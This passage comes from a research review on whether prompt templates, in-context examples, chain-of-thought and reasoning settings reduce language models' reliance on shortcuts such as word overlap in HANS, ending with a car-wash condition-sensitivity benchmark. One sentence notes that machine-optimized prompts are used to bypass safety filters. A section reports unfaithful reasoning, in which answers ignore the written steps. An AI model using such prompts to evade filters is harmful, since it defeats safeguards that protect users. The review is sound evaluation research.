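| Searched 2 | 49.9% | 83.9% | 61.3% | 52.7% | −8.6 |
| Searched 3 | 44.5% | 84.4% | 61.7% | 56.0% | −5.7 |

The four templates' zero-shot HANS scores lie within 1.3 points of each other, and finetuning lowered all of them. After finetuning, one searched template scored slightly higher than the handwritten one and two scored slightly lower. Differences of this size can easily come from chance, because identical training runs vary so much on HANS. The decline therefore doesn't depend on the wording of Utama and colleagues' handwritten template, which supports their claim that finetuning causes it.

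The comparison is weaker evidence about search in general because it covers one model and three templates, two of which are nearly identical. All three come from LM-BFF, which selects templates for their accuracy after finetuning, so the zero-shot scores do not show what would happen with a method like AutoPrompt, which optimizes a prompt for a model with fixed weights and has more opportunity to exploit that model's biases.

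An overall score of 62% could also mean 80% on entailments and 44% on non-entailments, or the reverse. New label words could easily cause such a gap, because a pretrained model may assign "Meaning" a much lower probability than "Yes" at the blank, whatever the sentences are. Only separate accuracies for the two halves of HANS could rule this out.

### Templates with irrelevant or misleading wording

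If a template works by explaining the task, a nonsensical one should do worse. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested this with more than 30 handwritten templates for NLI, in five categories:

| Category | Example of the text around the hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that" [hypothesis]? |
| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as" [hypothesis]? |
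| Extremely misleading | "Is this a sports news?" [hypothesis] |
| Irrelevant | A remark about cooking with bonito flakes, then the hypothesis |
| Null | No text other than the two sentences |

They ran most of their experiments on RTE. Their models included ALBERT (a relative of BERT with 235 million parameters), several sizes of T5, and T0 (a version of T5 trained on many tasks written as instructions). They finetuned these on 4 to 256 examples, and gave GPT-3 examples in its prompt.

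Models learned just as fast with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones. T0 did better with moderately misleading templates than with extremely misleading ones, while ALBERT did the opposite. On the whole, models did much worse with null templates, so they were not simply ignoring the extra text. Webson and Pavlick found no qualitative difference when they repeated the experiments on HANS.

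Label words mattered far more than templates. After 32 training examples, ALBERT's median accuracy was 22.2 points higher with "yes" for entailment and "no" for non-entailment than with the two words reversed. T0 often learned faster from an irrelevant or misleading template with the labels "yes" and "no" than from a good instruction with the labels "cat" and "dog". A search that replaces the label words may therefore change a model's behavior more than one that replaces only the template.

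One moderately misleading template includes the question of whether there are "lots of similar words" in the hypothesis. This is the overlap heuristic written as an instruction, and a model that followed it would answer "yes" to every pair in HANS. The 3-billion-parameter T0 did about as well with moderately misleading templates as with instructive ones. It may have judged entailment despite the question, or it may have relied on similar words under both kinds of template. Accuracy on RTE cannot separate these explanations, but accuracy on each half of HANS could, if the evaluator reported it for this template alone.

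Finetuning probably partly explains why wording matters so little. A model trained on examples that all contain the same irrelevant remark can learn to do the task despite it. This would also explain why the four templates Utama and colleagues tested ended up within half a point of each other on MNLI, although their zero-shot scores had differed by almost 7 points.

Without finetuning or examples, most models in Webson and Pavlick's study were barely better than chance, so little can be learned about wording from their results. T0 did better, and its most broadly trained version, T0++, was the only model that did significantly better with instructive templates than with every other category of template. Yet it scored 78% when the template asked whether the text was grammatical, the same as with a proper instruction. If it had judged grammar, it would have scored 52.7%, because all the sentences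 in RTE are grammatical.

### How well learned prompts hold up

Ishibashi, Bollegala and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Discrete Prompts*, examined whether AutoPrompt's prompts capture the NLI task or accidental features of the training examples. They used RoBERTa-large with MNLI and CommitmentBank (CB), a smaller collection of short texts. For comparison, they finetuned the same model with a handwritten template. Both methods used 200 training examples, and the figures are averages over four such samples.

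| Test | AutoPrompt, CB | AutoPrompt, MNLI | Handwritten and finetuned, CB | Handwritten and finetuned, MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 68.3% | 37.7% | 95.1% | 65.5% |
| Prompt words in random order | 54.2% | 34.3% | 92.7% | 59.3% |
| Learned on the other dataset | 42.9% | 36.1% | 43.8% | 43.4% |

On CB, AutoPrompt's prompts depended heavily on word order, even though the order looks arbitrary to a reader. Both these prompts and the finetuned models transferred badly between CB and MNLI. When Ishibashi and colleagues deleted the finetuned model's whole template apart from the blank, it still scored 94.6% on CB, so finetuning had made the wording almost irrelevant there. The same deletion lowered accuracy to 52.6% on MNLI.

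The low MNLI score makes it hard to test AutoPrompt for the overlap heuristic. The model scored 37.7%, only a few points above the 33% expected from guessing. If such a prompt produced a small heuristic gap on HANS, it would probably be because the model was barely doing the task. Shin and colleagues got a better result on SICK-E, which shows that the method's success varies a lot between datasets.

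Ishibashi and colleagues also edited the hypotheses of 100 pairs by hand, sometimes preserving the correct label and sometimes reversing it. Edits that reversed the label lowered the finetuned model's accuracy on CB from 95.5% to 41.8% and AutoPrompt's from 54.5% to 42.3%. On MNLI, the finetuned model's accuracy fell from 71.0% to 61.2% and AutoPrompt's from 40.5% to 39.4%. They conclude that AutoPrompt is relatively more robust to such edits because it lost a smaller share of its accuracy. But AutoPrompt started with lower accuracy, and after the edits it was about as accurate as the finetuned model on CB and much less accurate on MNLI.

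The finetuned model's collapse on CB suggests that it often kept its old answer after the deciding fact changed, but the edits don't show whether word overlap was the cause. In one published example, the premise mentions a family's eldest boy, and the edit changes a contradicted hypothesis about daughters into an entailed one about a boy. The new hypothesis shares the word "boy" with the premise, so a model that relied on overlap would be more likely to switch to the right answer.

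The study also finetuned the model's weights with the handwritten template but left them unchanged with AutoPrompt. The results therefore compare two ways of adapting a model and can't show whether a searched template is better or worse than a handwritten one under the same training.

### How template choice interacts with other choices

Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Mind the instructions*, studied larger models with handwritten templates. They first compared finetuned RoBERTa models with LLaMA and Alpaca models of 7 to 65 billion parameters on challenge sets including HANS and PAWS. The LLaMA and Alpaca models received worked examples in the prompt. Alpaca is LLaMA further trained to follow instructions.

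For each kind of model, they plotted scores on the challenge sets against scores on the ordinary datasets and fitted a line through zero. A slope of 1 means the models did equally well on both, after an adjustment for guessing. The slopes were significantly closer to 1 for prompted models than for finetuned ones on every task, and the instruction-tuned models did slightly better than the others. However, the prompted models scored lower overall.

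Weber and colleagues then took the examples from the challenge sets instead of the ordinary datasets. This helped the finetuned models a great deal but made little difference to the prompted ones. They conclude that spurious correlations in the examples are only a minor problem for prompted models. The experiment is good evidence that these models do not learn the shortcut from a handful of examples. It can't rule out that they had already learned it in pretraining, because a model that already relied on the shortcut would also be unaffected by a change of examples.

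In a second experiment, Weber and colleagues varied ten features of the setup, including model size, the number of examples, calibration and the template, and tested all 1,536 combinations. They used 600 examples from Adversarial NLI, a dataset that people wrote to fool models, so the results concern prompt sensitivity in NLI rather than overlap. Accuracy for the large models ranged from below chance to 67%. Template quality had the largest effect, which depended on many of the other features. Calibration lowered average accuracy in all but the smallest models, and its effect depended the most on the rest of the setup.

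Weber and colleagues examined 15 templates and found two groups that were both accurate but led to very different predictions. The four templates in the HANS comparison have similar zero-shot scores, but they too may lead to different answers on individual pairs. Larger models and instruction-tuned ones gave more consistent answers across templates, so the choice of wording should matter less for them.

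### How models process machine-generated prompts

Handwritten and searched prompts can produce similar answers in different ways. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) compared prompts for retrieving facts, such as a place's continent, from OPT models with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. In the larger model, accuracy averaged 28.8% with handwritten prompts and 46.1% with AutoPrompt's searched prompts, although AutoPrompt's text was far less predictable to the model.

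Kervadec and colleagues also measured how much two prompts for the same task activated the same internal units, on a scale from 0 to 100. Prompts of the same type scored between 33 and 66, but a prompt written by a person and a machine-generated one never scored above 26. They suggest that models process unnatural text along a separate pathway. If this also happens in NLI, a model might use its knowledge of grammar less under an AutoPrompt template, even when its accuracy on ordinary pairs is good. The three searched templates that Utama and colleagues tested contain ordinary English, so they didn't test this possibility.

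Later research makes these prompts look less mysterious. *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 208 ten-token prompts that made the language model Pythia produce a particular sentence. In 73% of them, at least one token could be deleted without changing the output. Many of the other tokens were fillers that could be replaced with many unrelated tokens, while some were keywords loosely related to the output's meaning. The last token had by far the most influence and usually led naturally into the sentence that followed. Some of the same patterns appeared in ordinary text, which suggests that models handle the two kinds of prompt less differently than the separate activations imply.

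The study also calls the original purpose of such prompts, which was to replace handwritten ones, "somewhat obsolete" because newer models respond well to natural language. Researchers now study them mainly because attackers can use them to bypass safety filters. For current chat models, the more relevant question is what optimizers that produce readable prompts select for.

### Whether searched prompts transfer between models

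An automatically searched prompt is fitted to the model used in the search. In *Can Discrete Information Extraction Prompts Generalize Across Language Models?*, Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) tested AutoPrompt's fact-retrieval prompts on 15 models. Prompts found with BERT-base gave 50.1% accuracy on BERT-base and 47.0% on BERT-large. They gave 37.8% on RoBERTa-large, compared with 44.1% for prompts found with that model, and 4.7% on the smallest GPT-2, compared with 11.4% for prompts found with that model.

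Using two models in the search sometimes improved average accuracy across all 15 models. When BERT-base generated the candidate tokens and T5-large selected among them, the average was 29.5%, compared with 26.9% for BERT-base alone. But when T5-large generated the candidates and a medium-sized GPT-2 selected among them, the average was 16.0%, lower than the 18.9% for T5-large alone. The prompts that transferred best contained more real English words and depended less on word order.

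These experiments concern facts and don't measure whether reliance on overlap transfers along with accuracy. They do give a reason to test a searched template again on each new model. A template that keeps the heuristic gap small in RoBERTa-large may depend on features of that model's vocabulary or label preferences that another model doesn't share.

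## Whether examples and step-by-step reasoning in the prompt reduce reliance

A prompt can include worked examples and can ask the model to write out its reasoning before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting). Both could reduce reliance on word overlap. Examples may clarify that the task is about meaning, and reasoning gives the model a chance to work out who did what before it chooses a label. But examples from MNLI rarely contradict the overlap heuristic, and a model can write a plausible argument for a wrong answer.

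### Shortcut Suite

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, used a collection of tests called Shortcut Suite to compare four kinds of prompt on eight models: zero-shot, zero-shot with a request to think step by step, three random MNLI examples, and three examples with reasoning written by GPT-4. Newer models have since replaced all eight models.

The suite covers six shortcuts. It tests each of the three HANS heuristics on 3,000 HANS pairs. For the other three shortcuts, Yuan and colleagues altered MNLI pairs in ways meant to leave the correct label unchanged. For one, they added a trivially true statement with a negation, such as "and green is not red," to the hypothesis. For another, they repeated a phrase like "red is red" five times at the start or end of a sentence. For the third, they used a program to rewrite the premise in the style of the Bible.

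The table shows the results on lexical overlap. Each cell gives accuracy on entailments, then on non-entailments, in percent.

| Model | Zero-shot | Examples | Reasoning | Examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.5 / 83.8 | 93.3 / 38.7 | 75.3 / 77.3 | 85.3 / 75.3 |
| GPT-4 | 96.7 / 100.0 | 96.7 / 99.3 | 94.0 / 100.0 | 95.3 / 100.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 81.3 / 97.7 | 95.3 / 92.9 | 68.0 / 94.6 | 86.1 / 64.5 |
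| LLaMA2-Chat 7B | 76.9 / 40.0 | 66.5 / 75.3 | 71.2 / 46.0 | 78.1 / 34.9 |
| LLaMA2-Chat 13B | 99.0 / 42.2 | 97.5 / 48.5 | 59.7 / 74.6 | 72.1 / 51.1 |
| LLaMA2-Chat 70B | 66.9 / 40.7 | 100.0 / 3.6 | 74.4 / 69.7 | 78.2 / 66.2 |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 75.4 / 41.7 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 82.9 / 32.0 | 94.6 / 9.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.9 / 96.2 | 84.4 / 84.7 | 76.5 / 94.7 | 88.3 / 58.6 |

Averaged over the eight models, the heuristic gap was 10 points zero-shot, 36 with examples, 2 with step-by-step reasoning and 27 with both, but average accuracy over the two halves stayed between 71% and 74% with all four prompts. The choice of prompt affected how often the models answered "entailment" much more than how well they told the two classes apart.

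Adding examples lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on non-entailments by 45 points, but its sensitivity (*d′*) only fell from about 1.5 to 1.2. Most of the drop came from a strong shift toward answering "entailment." The criterion *c* moved from 0.24 to −0.89, which alone would have lowered accuracy by about 40 points. The zero-shot score was also inflated because GPT-3.5 labeled too many ordinary MNLI pairs "neutral," and on HANS that answer counts as non-entailment.

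With examples in the prompt, LLaMA2 70B accepted almost all overlapping pairs. Its accuracy on entailments was 100%, so *d′* can't be calculated, but its average accuracy across the two halves was 51.8%, close to guessing. Step-by-step reasoning without examples greatly improved the model's *d′*, from 0.2 to 1.2.

The 13-billion-parameter version shows that the gap alone can be misleading. With reasoning, its gap went from 57 points to −15, but the model became worse at the task, with *d′* falling from 2.1 to 0.9.

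Yuan and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting notably reduces reliance on shortcuts. They cite LLaMA2 13B, whose accuracy on non-entailments rose from 0.8% to 41.7% on the constituent heuristic. But its accuracy on entailments fell from 95.9% to 53.9%, so the average went from 48.4% to 47.8%. GPT-4's improvement on the same heuristic is more convincing, because its accuracy on non-entailments rose from 80% to 94% with almost no loss on entailments. On the subsequence heuristic, however, chain-of-thought prompting lowered GPT-4's accuracy on non-entailments from 73.5% to 61.3%.

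### Which examples the prompt contains

Three MNLI pairs can hardly teach a model the overlap heuristic, so the examples probably affect a tendency the model already has. The mix of labels may matter too, as it did for Megatron-Turing.

Yuan and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 examples drawn from the shortcut datasets themselves. On lexical overlap, the model scored 86.3% on entailments and 90.3% on non-entailments, both above its zero-shot accuracy, and *d′* rose to 2.4. On the other two HANS heuristics, average accuracy also improved, although accuracy on non-entailments was slightly lower than zero-shot. They describe the results as better than with MNLI examples but still worse than zero-shot, although their lexical overlap figures contradict the second claim.

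By contrast, Weber and colleagues found that examples from challenge sets made little difference to prompted LLaMA and Alpaca models. GPT-3.5 may learn more from its prompt than those models do. It may also have picked up the sentence patterns that the HANS examples share with the test pairs.

### Larger models

Shortcut Suite also concludes that larger models use shortcuts more, both zero-shot and with in-context examples, but its results support this only in part. GPT-4, probably one of the largest models tested, had nearly perfect accuracy on lexical overlap with every kind of prompt. With zero-shot prompts, the three LLaMA2 models were about equally accurate on lexical overlap non-entailments, and the largest was the most accurate on subsequence and constituent non-entailments.

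The claim does hold for LLaMA2 with in-context examples, where accuracy on overlap non-entailments fell from 75.3% to 48.5% to 3.6% as the models got larger. Results for LLaMA3 were mixed. Zero-shot, the 70-billion-parameter model beat the 8-billion-parameter one on both lexical overlap entailments and non-entailments, but on constituent non-entailments it scored 11.1% and the smaller model scored 40.1%.

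### Other shortcuts and the quality of the reasoning

GPT-4 had more trouble with the altered MNLI pairs than with overlap. Its zero-shot accuracy was 85.6% on the original pairs, 54.3% with an added negation, 67.4% with repeated phrases and 70.0% with Bible-style premises. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 4 points for negation and 8 for repetition, but lowered it by 4 on the original pairs. The drops on the altered pairs don't all show that the model used a shortcut, since repeated irrelevant text can cause errors without pointing to any label.

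GPT-4 and Gemini Pro also scored lower at zero-shot paraphrase detection on PAWS than on Quora Question Pairs. GPT-4 scored 64.2% on PAWS and 73.7% on Quora Question Pairs, while Gemini Pro scored 47.4% and 75.9%. Yuan and colleagues did not test whether step-by-step reasoning helps on PAWS.

A model's step-by-step reasoning can itself rely on the shortcut. In one case, the premise was "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" and the hypothesis said that the professor recommended the banker. Gemini Pro wrote that the hypothesis restated the premise, called the two sentences syntactically identical and answered "entailment."

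Yuan and colleagues measured such failures by using a separate NLI model to check for contradictions between the steps of each explanation. For most models, fewer than half of the explanations passed. The measure is doubtful on HANS, though, because only 11.3% of GPT-4's explanations for overlap non-entailments passed, even though it got all of those pairs right. A correct explanation has to mention a premise and a hypothesis that conflict, and the check may treat that conflict as a contradiction in the explanation.

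### Examples that fit two rules

In-context examples often leave the task unclear. If the hypothesis shares its words with the premise in every entailment example and in no others, the examples don't show whether the task is to judge entailment or word overlap. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) deliberately built such prompts in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. Each prompt had 16 examples labeled "1" or "0," and two rules fit the labels equally well. The researchers then tested the model on 1,200 inputs for which the two rules gave different labels.

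In half of these test pairs for overlap, the premise entailed the hypothesis but the two did not overlap. In the other half, they overlapped but the premise did not entail the hypothesis. A model that always gives the same answer therefore scores 50% whether its answers are scored by entailment or by overlap, so label bias can't be mistaken for reliance on overlap, as it can be on HANS.

Davinci, the original GPT-3, followed overlap on 69.5% of the pairs. Text-davinci-002, a later version trained to follow instructions, followed overlap on only 39.2% and entailment on the rest. On yes-no questions about a passage, davinci followed overlap 58.9% of the time and text-davinci-002 did so 28.7% of the time. The preference for a surface cue also depended on the task. When the choice was between a review's sentiment and its final punctuation mark, both models followed sentiment at least 98% of the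 time.

Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models toward entailment. The table shows how often each model followed entailment when it conflicted with overlap.

| Change to the prompt | Davinci | Text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 60.8% |
| "Entailed?" with the labels "yes" and "no" | 29.4% | 64.6% |
| Instruction to judge entailment | 37.9% | 70.9% |
| Fixed explanation after each example | 44.5% | 66.4% |
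| Half the examples replaced with ones that only entailment explains | 54.9% | 73.1% |

Every change helped the instruction-trained model, which already leaned toward entailment. Only the unambiguous examples got davinci past 50%. Si and colleagues found the same pattern across tasks, with prompt changes working best when the model already favored the intended rule or had no strong preference.

Label words could strongly affect which rule a model used when they named something about the content of the text. When the rival rule was whether a pair came from a government document or from fiction, labels naming the source raised text-davinci-002's use of that rule from 28.7% to 95.5%.

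For overlap, by contrast, an instruction to check whether all the words in the second sentence appear in the first slightly lowered text-davinci-002's use of the shortcut, from 39.2% to 35.4%. Si and colleagues suggest that overlap is hard for models to recognize. If so, shared words influence a model's answers even though the model cannot apply the shortcut as a rule on request. This may also be why T0 did so well in Webson and Pavlick's experiments with a template that asked about similar words.

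### Reasoning about grammar

If a model errs because it doesn't use its knowledge of grammar, reasoning explicitly about grammar should help. Mueller, Webson and colleagues tested this in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023), using HANS and ten models from the GPT, PaLM and Llama 2 families. Each prompt contained eight MNLI examples, which had only answers in one version and, in the other, a short handwritten analysis before each answer that named the subjects, objects and verbs of the two sentences. The test used 100 pairs for each combination of heuristic and label.

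The figures below are medians over the ten models.

| Heuristic | Entailments, answers only | Entailments, with analysis | Non-entailments, answers only | Non-entailments, with analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 84% | 98% | 96.5% | 93% |
| Subsequence | 98.5% | 98% | 56.5% | 47% |
| Constituent | 96% | 98.5% | 52% | 12.5% |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompting can make models rely more on such heuristics. That fits the constituent results, where accuracy on non-entailments collapsed and accuracy on entailments had little room to improve. It fits the lexical overlap results less well, since eight of the ten models still got at least 84% of the non-entailments right with chain-of-thought prompting. For text-davinci-002, accuracy went from 84% on entailments and 98% on non-entailments to 98% and 84%, which is a change in label bias with no change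 in *d′*.

Two models failed on the overlap non-entailments. GPT-3's accuracy on them dropped from 86% to 0%, while it accepted every entailment. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 5% of the non-entailments and 16% of the entailments right. A model that always gave the same answer would have scored 100% on one half, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies may often have lacked a usable answer.

The analyses may be part of the problem because they list grammatical roles but don't explain how a difference in roles affects the answer. In one published output, the model lists subjects and verbs for "The lawyer was advised by the actor" and "The lawyer advised the actor," gets several of them wrong, and answers "Yes."

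The benefits in Shortcut Suite came mainly from reasoning without examples, so its apparent contradiction with these findings may reflect the different prompts. When Yuan and colleagues combined reasoning with MNLI examples, average accuracy on overlap non-entailments was 57.5%, compared with 73.6% for reasoning alone. In both studies, models leaned more toward "entailment" when reasoning followed MNLI examples.

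Mueller and colleagues also tested grammar outside NLI. In one task, the model saw eight examples and then had to turn a statement into a question. Two rules fit all the examples, moving the main auxiliary verb to the front and moving whichever auxiliary came first. The rules give different questions for "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks," where the correct question begins with "Haven't."

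Step-by-step reasoning tended to raise accuracy on sentences like the examples, but not on sentences where the rules diverge. Models trained on more program code did better on the second kind, although code training gave no consistent advantage on HANS. Most errors came from a third rule, moving the auxiliary without a negation. Half the verbs in the examples were negated, so this bias must have already been in the models.

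### Whether the answer follows the reasoning

Step-by-step reasoning can correct a shortcut only if the final answer depends on that reasoning. In the grammar tasks, Mueller and colleagues had models write their analysis as Python code, which made the analysis easy to compare with the answer. Models that analyzed sentences more accurately also followed their analysis more consistently, with a correlation of 0.87.

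Agreement between a model's written analysis and its answer doesn't prove that the analysis produced the answer. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, tested whether the answer depends on the written steps in small transformers trained on two-step arithmetic. They replaced the written intermediate result with a random number and checked whether the final answer changed. It changed when the training data had few errors in the intermediate steps. Above a critical error rate, the models learned to calculate the answer straight from the question and ignore the intermediate result they had written. The same test on HANS would swap the subject and object in a model's analysis and check whether its label changes.

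### Explanations added to the examples

A prompt can explain in ordinary language why each example has its label, instead of listing grammatical roles. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) compared prompts with eight plain examples to prompts in which each example also had an explanation. People wrote some of the explanations, and GPT-3.5 wrote others after seeing a few of the human ones. The model being tested had to produce an explanation along with its answer. Examples for HANS came from SNLI, and those for PAWS came from Quora Question Pairs.

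| Model | HANS, plain | HANS, human explanations | HANS, GPT-3.5 explanations | PAWS, plain | PAWS, GPT-3.5 explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 54.0% | 56.0% | 58.2% | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | 71.0% | 64.3% | 77.4% | 57.7% | 61.5% |
| Vicuna 30B | 69.4% | 62.9% | 74.5% | 69.7% | 70.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 65.7% | 65.2% | 73.3% | 44.5% | 46.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72.4% | 71.0% | 76.0% | 42.9% | 54.0% |

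GPT-3.5's explanations raised every HANS score by 4 to 8 points, while human-written explanations lowered four of the five. He et al. found that models imitating the human explanations often just copied the premise and hypothesis. GPT-3.5's explanations did worse when it wrote them without first seeing human examples, apparently because they were too long. Asking for shorter ones recovered much of the loss.

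The content of the explanations mattered as well. When He and colleagues attached each explanation to the wrong example, GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than with no explanations, so the benefit didn't come just from more text in the prompt.

Choosing better examples was less effective than adding explanations. The best of three methods for selecting examples that resemble the test pair raised Zephyr's accuracy on SNLI from 67.1% to 79.9%. On seven challenge sets, including HANS, it raised the average only from 57.2% to 59.7%, while explanations raised it to 63.7%. The other two methods did worse than random examples on the challenge sets.

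He and colleagues report only overall accuracy on HANS, so the gains could come from either half of the dataset. The gains probably don't come only from a shift in label bias, since a shift large enough to matter would often lower overall accuracy, but the size of any change in *d′* is unknown. The PAWS scores are low. Always answering "not a paraphrase" would score about 69%, and only Mistral and Vicuna did better, both by a small margin.

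### Reasoning models of 2025 and 2026

Developers now train models to reason at length before they answer, and users can often switch this "thinking" off or control its length. There seem to be no published HANS or PAWS results for these models. Research on current models has measured other shortcuts, and some of it uses the word differently. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026), for example, defines shortcut reasoning as using a hint or a loophole in the grading to reach an answer. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that thinking lowered the shortcut rate of the open model Qwen3-32B from 2.8% to 1.8%, but on a different kind of test from HANS and PAWS.

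The closest test of grammar is CenterBench, from *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025). It asks questions about sentences with nested clauses, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed." Half the sentences describe plausible events. The other half have the same structure but describe implausible events, so a model that guesses from general knowledge will do worse on that half.

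When they answered without reasoning first, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 scored about 80% on sentences with one nested clause and between 24% and 52% on those with six. They did equally well on plausible and implausible sentences with one or two nested clauses, but did better on plausible ones when there were three or more. Reasoning first improved accuracy, although the models still sometimes favored the plausible reading over the grammatical one in their written reasoning. HANS rules out plausibility as a shortcut by design, so these results don't apply to the overlap shortcut.

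The best models no longer seem to have this weakness on syllogisms, a simpler form of inference. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compared the answers of 14 models with the logical validity and the believability of each conclusion. The open reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B judged validity correctly 99.5% of the time, and its answers matched believability only about as often as chance. The answers of the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B matched believability more often than validity.

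*Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how thinking affects the inferences models draw from a sentence. Listeners who hear "Some boys play" usually infer that not all of them do, although this doesn't follow logically. The study kept each model's weights fixed and varied only the amount of thinking. In 30 of 40 open models, full-length thinking made the strictly logical reading of "some" or "or" more common. In GPT-5, high effort lowered acceptance of the "not all" inference by 20.6 points compared with minimal effort.

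A stricter standard of inference could help a model reject false hypotheses in HANS, but it could also just make the model answer "no" more often. Results also depend on how long the model thinks. In Qwen3-8B, stopping the thinking after 128 tokens raised acceptance of the "not all" inference by 37.2 points compared with no thinking, while stopping it after 1,024 tokens lowered acceptance by 21.8 points. The models in Shortcut Suite wrote only a few short steps, so their results may not apply well to models that reason for thousands of tokens.

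The effect of thinking also depended on the question format. Thinking made Claude Sonnet 4.6 accept the "not all" inference 21.2 points more often with yes-no questions, but 5.1 points less often when the model chose among three options without "yes" or "no" labels. A test of reasoning models on HANS would likewise need to compare question formats at each level of thinking.

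## Whether instructions to check conditions make answers track them

A prompt can instruct a model to check the conditions that its answer depends on. Researchers have hardly tested such instructions on lexical overlap, but in 2026 several groups tested them on practical advice, where a different surface cue competes with the fact that should decide the answer. The instructions looked useful in tests where the condition always applied, but much less useful in tests that included cases where it didn't.

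### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a Mastodon user asked four chat assistants whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away to wash his car. All four recommended walking, although he needed the car there to wash it. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a later test of 53 models in which only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

The shortcut is to choose walking when the distance is short. It fails here because the car must be at the destination, which is an unstated condition.

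A model may correctly answer "drive" to this question because it took the condition into account, or because it treats driving as the safe choice in any question of this kind. Asking about a trip to the same car wash to buy a gift card distinguishes the two cases, since only a model that took the condition into account will switch to walking.

Li and colleagues write two versions of each scenario. In the Active version the condition applies, and in the Removed version a small edit takes it away. One edit replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp.

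### Selectivity

Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the probability that a model chooses the cautious action, such as driving, in the Active version, and *p*<sub>R</sub> the probability that it does so in the Removed version. Selectivity is the difference:

$$S = p_A - p_R$$

A model that always responds correctly to the condition has a selectivity of 1. A model that ignores the condition has a selectivity of 0, whichever action it prefers. The average of a model's accuracy on the two versions is

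$$B = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p_A + (1-p_R)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+S)$$

Accuracy on the Active items alone is *p*<sub>A</sub>. Subtracting *B* from it gives

$$p_A - B = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p_R - (1-p_A)\right]$$

The term *p*<sub>R</sub> is how often the model applies the condition when it is absent, and 1 − *p*<sub>A</sub> is how often it misses the condition when it is present. Active accuracy therefore overstates performance whenever false applications are more common than misses. If a model always answers "drive," both *p*<sub>R</sub> and *p*<sub>A</sub> are 1. Its Active accuracy is 100%, but its average accuracy is 50% and its selectivity is 0.

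Label bias affects selectivity. In signal detection terms, *p*<sub>A</sub> is a hit rate and *p*<sub>R</sub> is a false alarm rate. A model with a *d′* of 2 has a selectivity of 0.68 if it is unbiased and 0.48 if its criterion *c* is −1. A change in selectivity is easier to interpret when both probabilities are known.

### How the answer changes with distance

If a model's answer depends on the condition that the car must be at the car wash, the distance there should not matter. To test this, Li and colleagues varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers in 14 steps, both for the car wash and for a coffee shop, where walking makes sense at short range. They used seven open models with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters. The score was the log-probability of "WALK" minus that of "DRIVE," so a positive score means "WALK" was more likely.

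If the condition determined a model's answers, its car-wash curve would be flat and below zero, but none of the seven models produced such a curve. Their scores fell with distance much as they did for the coffee shop, and the correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97. The condition lowered the car-wash curve by an average of 2.0 to 10.1 log-odds, depending on the model. In six models, this was too small a drop to make driving the answer at short distances, and they switched to driving only at distances between 200 meters and 3 kilometers.

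The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving at every distance. But its curve had the same downward slope, and its preference for walking was weak even for coffee 10 meters away. Li and colleagues conclude that the model gets the question right because its curve starts low. Prompts about filling up at a gas station and replacing a tire gave similar curves. Across the three errands, the other six models preferred driving on only 9 of 108 prompts.

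The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, since any two curves that fall steadily with distance will correlate. A model could also treat the condition as decisive and still become more confident about driving as the distance grows. Six models changing their answer with distance, when the right answer stayed the same, is stronger evidence. The method also reads the probabilities before the model has written any reasoning, so its results may not apply to a model that reasons first.

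The condition had a larger effect in some other scenarios. When a cheaper shop could not provide the service the user needed, five of six models chose the suitable shop at every price difference, although their scores still changed with the price.

### Ten models on paired questions

Li and colleagues built the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts about everyday decisions, to measure how common the problem is. Fourteen models averaged 84.2% accuracy on the 142 basic questions where a hidden condition applies. They averaged 61.5% when the condition was that an object must be at the destination, as with the car wash, but at least 81.7% for every other type of condition. On 19 scenarios with three versions of the same cue, weakening the cue raised accuracy from 70.0% with the strongest version to 84.3% with the weakest.

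HOB also contains versions without the condition, but these often change much more than the deciding fact, and they differ in length from the originals by about 10 words on average. For a cleaner comparison, the researchers built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios whose Active and Removed versions differ in length by at most two words. Five people judged each version, and a scenario qualified only if at least four agreed on the better action for each version and that action changed between the two.

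Ten models then chose between two labeled actions, seven times per prompt. The last column shows Active accuracy minus the average accuracy over both versions, in percentage points.

| Model | Cautious action, Active | Cautious action, Removed | Selectivity | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 0.876 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 12.1% | 0.843 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 16.7% | 0.826 | 8.0 |
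| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 18.4% | 0.816 | 9.2 |
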